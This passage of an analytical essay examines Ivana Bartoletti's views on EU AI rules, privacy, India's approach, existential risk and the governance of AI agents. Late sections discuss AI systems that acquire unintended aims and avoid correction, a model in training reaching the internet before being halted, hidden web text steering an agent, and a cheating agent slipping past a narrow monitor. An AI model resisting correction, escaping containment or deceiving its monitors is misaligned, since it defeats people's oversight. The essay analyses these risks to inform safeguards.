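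| Minimal risk | Most other systems | The Act adds no duties specific to the use |

Bartoletti's fullest comment on the Act is in her 2024 book, which she wrote after negotiators reached a political agreement but before she had all the details. She thought it was too early to judge the Act, but she wanted Europeans to celebrate being pioneers. She credited members of the European Parliament and campaigners with the requirement to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

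Bartoletti also describes how parliamentarians won only a partial ban on emotion recognition, software meant to read feelings from faces. Many of them wanted a complete ban, partly because there is no good evidence that it works. Governments resisted, and the final deal bans it at work and in education but allows it in migration control. A job applicant therefore has protection that an asylum seeker lacks. Bartoletti criticises this pattern elsewhere, so it's surprising that she treats it here mainly as an example of compromise.

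Bartoletti told Campolo that Europe considers risks to rights "rather than simply looking at the money invested in a model", which she said is the American approach. This oversimplifies American policy. The American measure that best fits her description is SB 1047, a Californian bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train, but California's governor had vetoed it about two weeks before the interview. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, which is close to Bartoletti's own view. Colorado had already passed a law on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and lending.

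The EU also uses something close to a spending test for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risks", such as helping with large cyberattacks, if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the threshold would take about 7 million hours of chip time and cost about $14 million.

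The AI Act's threshold for computing power used in training is sensible, because a general-purpose model has no single purpose to judge it by and computing power is a rough guide to what it can do. The threshold is only a starting point, since the Commission can add smaller models and a maker can argue that its large model should not count. So Bartoletti's description fits most of the Act but not its rules for the largest models.

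### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Draghi said in his 2025 speech that the first bans had caused no major complications, but he wanted to pause the high-risk stage until people better understood its drawbacks. Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change?* records a Commission official's reply that a pause was not being considered. Two months later, on 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to lighten the burden on companies (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

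The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reason was that many countries had not set up the bodies to check compliance and that technical standards were late. Companies use these standards to work out what a phrase like "human oversight" means in practice.

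*Digital omnibus on AI*, a commentary on the proposal by the law firm CMS, argues that the delay reduces no obligations and leaves the core safeguards intact. That is formally true, but someone a credit model wrongly rejects in early 2027 will not have the Act's high-risk protections. The delay also doesn't give Draghi what he wanted, because companies won't learn much about the drawbacks of rules they don't yet have to follow.

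The Omnibus also weakened a duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. Bartoletti considers digital literacy crucial, so she would presumably regret this change. But she does not seem to have commented publicly on the Omnibus, and her views could lead her to support or oppose the delay. The delay leaves vulnerable people waiting, although she also works with companies that would otherwise have had to comply without the standards. The Good Lobby (2026), a civil society group, argued in September that the Omnibus may even have made the rules more complicated.

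### Grok and the ban on "nudification"

The Omnibus also added a ban after a scandal over Grok, the AI system built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users posted photographs of women and asked Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children. Authorities in Britain, France and the EU opened investigations.

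Bartoletti told Patete in April that the case had made an already widespread problem visible. Her countermeasures included specific criminal offences, rapid removal, age checks for risky functions, watermarks, reporting channels, support for victims and bans on "nudify" models. A watermark helps when people might mistake a fake for a real photograph, but these images humiliated the women even though everyone knew Grok had made them. Removal comes after other people have seen and copied the picture. Only a ban or a technical safeguard acts before the harm occurs.

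A ban that covered only apps made for undressing people would have missed Grok, a general-purpose system. Spain proposed adding a new prohibition to the Act. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the Omnibus. The final ban is broader than Bartoletti's phrase suggests. It covers systems intended to produce realistic intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse.

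The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, less than a year after the scandal, so a democratic legislature can act fairly quickly when it wants to. But the lawmakers excluded partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity, which leaves out many of the scandal's bikini images of women. The Act's rules for users also don't apply to private, non-professional use. If a man privately makes such a picture of a colleague, that is a matter for criminal law, so Bartoletti was right to list specific offences as well.

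### The GDPR and privacy by design

The GDPR gives people the right to see, correct and in some cases erase the data that organisations hold about them. Organisations must report serious data breaches within 72 hours and can face fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Bartoletti describes accountability as arguably the law's most important principle, which requires an organisation to follow the rules and be able to show how it does so. She also presents the law as economic policy, because common rules let companies move data around the EU.

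Bartoletti told ISACA that privacy used to mean the right to be left alone, but now includes personal autonomy and freedom from manipulation, because algorithms select so much of what people see. Someone could agree to every use of their data and still lose privacy in this sense if a company uses that data to work out when they are most likely to gamble.

Privacy by design means building protection into a product from the start. For example, a shop that sells alcohol online needs to know whether a customer is an adult. It could store every customer's date of birth and try to keep the records safe, or it could store only a yes or no, which is much less useful to a thief. Bartoletti also recommends federated learning, in which a model trains on data where it is already stored, such as on people's phones, and only the resulting changes to the model go to the company.

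Bartoletti cites OpenAI as a bad example because it added privacy protections to ChatGPT after Italy's regulator stopped it from processing Italians' data in 2023. She describes this as protection "by reaction". A company that earns money from personal data has little reason to design a product that collects less, so Bartoletti welcomes a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice let competition authorities consider GDPR violations when deciding whether a dominant company, in this case Meta, has abused its position.

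### Can personal data be a public good?

Bartoletti told Campolo that society should treat the data large platforms collect as a public good and make it available to smaller developers and researchers. Her proposal fills a gap in the ten recommendations of 2019, which did nothing about the accumulation of data. It also seems to conflict with the GDPR, which is supposed to give people control over information about themselves. For example, a woman who lets a fitness app record her heart rate has not agreed to share it with 500 start-ups.

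Bartoletti argues that individual control never described data well. "There is no such thing as personal data that belongs to you only," she said in an interview with Känzig (2022) for *On Digital Ethics*. For example, a person with Covid who keeps it secret puts others at risk. She wants public institutions to set the rules for collecting and sharing data, so that people can use a website without having to check how it handles their data, just as they board a plane without inspecting the engine.

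The premise that one person's data can concern other people is sound, but it doesn't support sharing in particular. A DNA test reveals things about the customer's brothers and sisters, which is a good reason not to let the customer alone decide who sees the results. Other people's interests may require less sharing as easily as more. Public institutions can also abuse data, as the Dutch benefits scandal showed.

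EU law already has a limited version of what she wants. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law on dominant platforms, requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data about what people search for and click on. But such data is difficult to anonymise. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Bartoletti's proposal works best for data that says little about individuals, such as traffic flows or machine readings. For health records or search histories, she would need to say who may use them, for what purpose, and whether people can refuse.

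### Sensitive data and the search for bias

Data protection can also get in the way of equality. With some exceptions, the GDPR prohibits organisations from using data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation. But a company that doesn't know which applicants belong to a minority can't easily find out whether its software treats them worse.

Detecting unequal treatment can take a lot of data. Suppose a city uses software to score permit applications, and it approves half of the majority applicants but only 12 of 30 minority applicants. Equal treatment would give about 15 approvals, and a difference of three could easily be chance. The city would need records on a few hundred minority applicants to be reasonably confident of detecting a gap of this size.

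The AI Act originally let makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if no other data would do and they followed strict safeguards, such as limiting access and deleting the data once they had corrected the bias. The Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to makers and users of other AI. This is a reasonable compromise, and it should help with the kind of testing Bartoletti wants. Until December 2027, however, the Act lets a company that makes recruitment software look for bias but does not require it to, so a company that suspects bad results may choose not to look.

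### Her advice to India

In an interview during the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026, Bartoletti advised India against copying other countries' rules. The EU AI Act "doesn't suit India", she said, because it sets conditions in advance and comes from a completely different culture. She called India's "techno-legal" approach "a clever one". As she describes it, India avoids a single overarching law, judges AI by its real effects and uses technology for some of the governance. Software might record each person's consent and block any use of data that goes beyond it. If harm appears, the government checks whether existing law is enough and adds new rules if it isn't.

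This can be consistent with Bartoletti's belief in universal rights, because countries can secure the same right to equal treatment in different ways, through checks before sale or compensation afterwards. She didn't suggest that Indians have weaker rights, and she named AI's impact on women as the risk India underestimates.

The harder problem is that victims of a biased system often can't tell it has treated them unfairly, which Bartoletti and Xenidis gave as a reason to impose duties before harm occurs. This is as true in India as in Europe. Waiting for harm to appear works well for a deepfake, which the victim can see, but badly for a biased score.

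Technology meant to prevent harm can also cause it. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied the introduction of fingerprint checks for subsidised food in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce corruption, and people who had not previously registered their ID lost about 10 per cent of their benefits. The researchers could measure this because the state introduced the checks in randomly chosen areas first, which governments rarely do.

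Her praise for India also weakens her case against Draghi. According to The Brussels Times' *EU falls behind on growth a year after Draghi report*, he wanted hindsight to guide how the EU applies the AI Act, which is close to what she admires in Delhi. Bartoletti could reply that Europe has regulators with the money and staff to check systems in advance, while India would have to build that capacity first. That would be a good reason for different rules, but it is about institutions, and her main reason was culture.

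## Present harms, existential risk and the control of AI agents

Bartoletti advised India to wait for a harm and then adjust the rules, which only works if people can recover from the harm. Some AI researchers fear that AI could do irreversible harm by causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They call this existential risk. People who worry about AI have argued since 2023 over how much attention it deserves, and Bartoletti seems to have said very little about it.

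### What she has said about extreme risks

Her most alarming statement is still the comparison with nuclear weapons in her 2020 book, but it is unclear from this whether she thought AI could kill everyone or only that it needs treaties. After the release of ChatGPT she wrote an opinion piece, which appears on VentureBeat's page *Ivana Bartoletti, Wipro*. She opens by reporting that the AI company Anthropic and many others are worried about the technology's "destructive power", without presenting the worry as her own, and goes straight on to jobs, personal data and misinformation.

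In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, mainly about the most capable models. Bartoletti went to a fringe event on AI and work. Neff (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Diary*, recalls that Bartoletti "pushed all of us" to think about how civil society and academia could guide the debate on governance. This view about who should be heard would make sense whether the chance of extinction were high or tiny. After the Paris summit of 2025, Bartoletti told Dixit (2025), for *AI and trust*, that it was interesting because there was more talk of sustainability and privacy than at earlier summits.

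In February 2026, an interviewer in Delhi asked Bartoletti what framework the world could aspire to once there is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. She answered that governance is a "strategic capability" that helps organisations innovate in the long term, and that many companies don't get the returns they expect from AI. Later she said people should look beyond AI's capabilities to the capacity of businesses and countries to absorb and govern them, and gave deepfakes as an example.

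The first part of this doesn't answer the question, since a company can get excellent returns from a system that nobody will be able to control in five years. The second part is more useful. A country with trained inspectors and working courts can cope with more powerful systems than a country without them, so the danger depends on the gap between what AI can do and what institutions can handle. People who fear extinction could agree with all of this, but they would add that the gap is growing and that no institution has experience of supervising something cleverer than its staff.

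Bartoletti also told Aryan (2026), for *Technolegal approach of India on AI pragmatic*, that flexible rules suit a technology whose nature will change every few years. That uncertainty is equally a reason to prepare for bad outcomes. She should not be counted among either those who dismiss the risk of human extinction or those who fear it.

### The dispute of 2023

Others warned of existential risk much more explicitly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recounts that the institute also asked in the letter whether "we risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating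 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The pause letter cited a well-known paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. Within days they responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023). They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They saw the race to build bigger models as a series of choices made for profit, and thought regulators could hold companies accountable for those choices.

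This argument is stronger than the complaint that extinction sounds far-fetched. A two-day summit can cover only so much, and a minister can master only so many briefings. If the danger is a future superintelligence, the companies trying to build one seem the obvious advisers, and so gain influence over their own regulation. Officials are less likely to consult a parent whom a fraud-detection system has wrongly accused, because that parent doesn't look like an expert. Bartoletti's plea to include civil society at Bletchley fits well with this argument, although she doesn't appear to have blamed its exclusion on talk of extinction.

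In *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, Swali (2023) complained that the published programme did not specifically mention gender, even though critics had already alleged that British government systems withdrew benefits based on biased decisions. She still wanted the summit to cover the most capable models, which she said could also make cybercrime and sexual harassment worse. An essay in Noema likewise argues that work on surveillance, disinformation and military misuse would also help against longer-term dangers.

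People who worry about existential risk point out that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost everything. Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, so a system may end up with aims its makers didn't intend. Whatever those aims are, it will usually achieve more of them if it keeps running and has money and computing power. That gives it a reason to avoid correction, and if it is capable enough, it may succeed. Critics dispute each step, and the last can't be tested safely at full scale.

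The signatories don't need to be certain, though. When a hiring tool turns out to be biased, its owner can withdraw it and a court can order compensation. After a permanent loss of control, no court would have the power to order anything. So the research, which may take years, has to happen before the evidence is conclusive.

Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who signed the 2023 statement, defended it to Fortune (2026) in August. She said the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. This is honest but doesn't show much, because the chance of a large asteroid strike isn't zero either. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the odds at 10 to 20 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, which would outweigh nearly every other problem. If the true chance is ten thousand times smaller,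 the figure is 8,000. A government can't divide its budget using a calculation this sensitive to a guess. The argument from irreversibility is stronger, because it only requires the danger to be plausible and the preparation to be slow.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which concerned them more than catastrophe did.

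That is good evidence about the public but weaker evidence about governments. The Academy of Medical Sciences' *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), issued with three other British academies, called for work on both immediate and existential risks. In February 2025, however, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias. An institute with a fixed staff does have to choose which risks to work on. In the EU, though, fear of extinction played no part in the delay to the duties on high-risk AI systems.

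### How she would govern an agent

Bartoletti's job has brought her closer to the problem of control than her public remarks suggest, because her clients now use AI agents. These agents carry out tasks by themselves, for example by using accounts, files or other software. In an article for Wipro with two colleagues, she describes a client in Australia who asked how to realign an agent that strays from the organisation's basic beliefs, which is much the same question safety researchers have been asking for years.

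In Delhi she said that governance "has got nothing to do with compliance", then corrected herself to say it was more than compliance. She means that a company should decide what a system may do while designing it, instead of asking lawyers to approve the finished product. She told AI Magazine that most organisations can't say which AI systems they run, who owns them or what decisions they influence, so the first job is to list them. The Wipro article proposes setting limits before anyone builds an agent, controlling access and security during development, and monitoring the agent after release, with logs of what it did.

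In Delhi, Bartoletti gave the example of an agent that books a trip and has access to the traveller's bank account. Suppose a woman in Leeds wants four days in Lisbon. Under the Wipro rules, the agent can compare flights freely but can't spend money or use personal data without explicit permission. It finds free days in her calendar and picks a flight. It asks her before giving the airline her passport number, and again before paying £360. If the wrong sum leaves her account, the log should show at which step this happened. Wee (2026), in *Trust by design*, similarly argues for records that let people verify what an agent did and under whose authority.

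A careful designer would also give the agent a card number that works once, for up to £400, rather than access to the whole account. This limits the loss even if every other safeguard fails.

Bartoletti warned in the same interview that hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce, become riskier when one agent passes them to another. Suppose the calendar agent reads an American invitation for 5/6 as 5 June, when it means 6 May. The flight agent books June, the hotel agent matches the flight, and another agent asks the woman's employer for that week off. All the documents now agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake. If each step in a chain of 20 is right 98 per cent of the time and nothing corrects the errors, the whole chain is right only about 67 per cent of the time.

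She draws a bolder conclusion from such chains in AI Magazine. She argues that the many small decisions an agent makes are "not individually explainable in any meaningful sense", so governance should be based on a system's behaviour over time. For example, a travel company could examine 10,000 bookings to see how often the dates were wrong, or whether customers with foreign names paid more. This would catch frequent faults better than studying one booking.

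But it is hard to reconcile with the fifth recommendation of 2019, that public bodies should tell people how a machine decided their case. A system that performs well on average is little comfort to a family that has lost its housing priority. Bartoletti could say that the council can still work out what would have changed the result, even if it can't explain every step. If it can't do that either, her earlier principle suggests that it shouldn't use an agent for the decision.

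### Who pays when it goes wrong

Bartoletti's clearest legal proposal for agents is "non-delegable responsibility". She told AI Magazine that an organisation deploying an agent can't pass accountability to the agent, another company in the supply chain or the user who started it. The organisation remains responsible for the foreseeable consequences. If the Lisbon agent pays a fraudulent hotel, the woman can complain to the travel company that offered the agent, without having to find out whether the model, the payment software or the hotel's website was at fault.

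A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made it pay.

The word "foreseeable" could let companies off too easily, because no one can predict each step of an agent that makes thousands of small decisions. On the sensible reading, a company should foresee the kind of mistake, such as a payment to a fraudster, but need not foresee the exact steps that lead to it. Bartoletti also said in Delhi that users have to bear a lot of responsibility, and mentioned an Australian firm that gave a client an AI-written report full of errors. The two positions are compatible if she means professionals who pass on text they could have checked, but not if she means ordinary customers whose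 agent has already acted.

Her employer, Wipro, has an obvious commercial interest in these issues. Rediff's *Wipro To Train 10,000 AI Specialists With Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the specialists will work on Google's AI products for businesses. The article on governing agents ends by offering Wipro's help. At the Delhi summit, Wipro's Hari Shetty called the hype about AI risk "overstated", according to Digital Watch's *Shaping AI's Story Trust Responsibility & Real-World Outcomes* (2026), though his opinion is not evidence of hers.

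Spending limits and logs are still reasonable, but the claim that companies gain a competitive advantage by treating governance as a design principle is more doubtful. It is probably true when the customer is also the person at risk, since a traveller who loses money will use another service. But job applicants don't buy the screening software that rejects them, and the employers who do may never learn that it was unfair. In such cases trustworthiness is profitable only if the law makes it so, as Bartoletti has argued for most of her career.

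She commented on the Digital Omnibus in this spirit while it was still a proposal. Outsourcing Today's *Ivana Bartoletti, Wipro's Global Privacy and AI Governance Officer* (2026) quotes her describing it as an effort to make compliance more efficient and turn it into a competitive advantage for responsible organisations. The remark is too general to show what she thinks of the delay to the high-risk rules.

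### Is a person's approval enough?

Asking a human is the most appealing part of her method, and perhaps the weakest.

Automation bias applies to approval requests as much as to scores, and more frequent requests make it worse. If one request in 1,000 is bad, an employee who approves everything will be right 99.9 per cent of the time and will have no sign that they have stopped checking until the bad one arrives.

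Bartoletti addressed part of the problem when she told AI Magazine that employees who trust an agent as they would a knowledgeable colleague may override their own judgement. She argued that systems therefore shouldn't simulate emotions or claim understanding they can't have. Divyesh Vithlani of First Abu Dhabi Bank takes nearly the opposite view. According to Digital Watch, he sees an agent as "no different to a human", and his bank gives agents performance reviews and more freedom as they prove reliable. Widening an agent's powers gradually is reasonable, but a hundred correct flight bookings are weak evidence of how it would handle the payroll.

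Speed is another difficulty. Bartoletti told AI Magazine that agents often act "faster than any human can track". Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, cites an October survey in which 24 per cent of respondents let agents push changes into live systems without human review. Of those who tested AI before release, 42 per cent said that testing had missed failures, about half of which reached customers.

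Approval works best when it is rare and the person can see what they are approving. "Share passport details?" is a poor question if hidden text on a fake hotel page has prompted the agent to ask it, because the traveller can't see who will receive the number. For everything else, Bartoletti's idea of designing for failure is better than repeated requests for permission. It means assuming that agents will make mistakes and ensuring that people can recover from them, for example by booking refundable tickets.

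How the limit is enforced also matters. If the agent is only instructed to ask the customer before paying, the safeguard depends on the agent following that instruction. The bank can remove this dependence by refusing any payment without a code from the customer's phone. This makes little difference with a reliable agent, but fears about loss of control concern unreliable ones.

### Halting a model and monitoring agents

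Keeping a model off the internet is about the simplest limit a company can set, but it may still fail. If a model in training got online through a badly configured server, and its developer could stop it within 35 seconds of a halt order, a program sending 100 requests a second could send up to 3,500 in that time. It could also send requests before anyone gave the order.

The incident was far less serious than extinction, but it makes loss of control hard to dismiss as science fiction. A sceptic can fairly reply that OpenAI noticed the failure, stopped it and repaired it, as a step-by-step approach recommends. That worked because the failure was small enough to survive. Thirty-five seconds is also a long time for software. A program that sends 100 requests a second would send another 3,500 after somebody ordered it to stop.

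Bartoletti usually asks who decides, which is a good question here. The developer would choose when to stop and when to resume, but a serious mistake would affect people with no say in either decision. People who fear extinction and people who distrust corporate power have the same reason to want an outside inspector.

No inspector can watch every step an agent takes, and Bartoletti suggested in the Wipro article that "we may need agents to monitor each other". A monitor that checked the original invitation would catch the wrong date in the Lisbon bookings. Cheating may be harder to catch. If a booking agent gets the dates right but meets its budget by leaving out the baggage fee, a monitor that checks only the dates and the total will approve the trip.

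A monitor built on the same model as the agent may also make the same mistakes. A company would do better to use a different model for the monitor and test it with bookings that contain deliberate faults.

### Where the two concerns part

Many of Bartoletti's measures help with both present harms and loss of control. A log lets a customer prove that an agent took her money, and lets an investigator see how a model reached the internet. Restricting access protects medical records and limits what a misbehaving system can reach. A company can't shut down agents it doesn't know it runs, whether they are harming people or escaping its control.

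Keeping an AI agent under control does not by itself help people whom its owner treats unjustly. An agent that followed every instruction could have suspended the Dutch parents' benefits faster than the officials did. Likewise, a model that scores men and women identically can still get around its containment.

Her principle of non-delegable responsibility works less well for catastrophes than for everyday harms. Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. That is enough for a lost holiday, but not for a catastrophe that bankrupts the company or leaves nobody to sue. The principle also applies to the organisation that "put the system into the world", but a model could get past its limits while still in training. Extending the duty to training would cover such cases and fit her belief that responsibility begins with design, but she doesn't appear to have proposed it.
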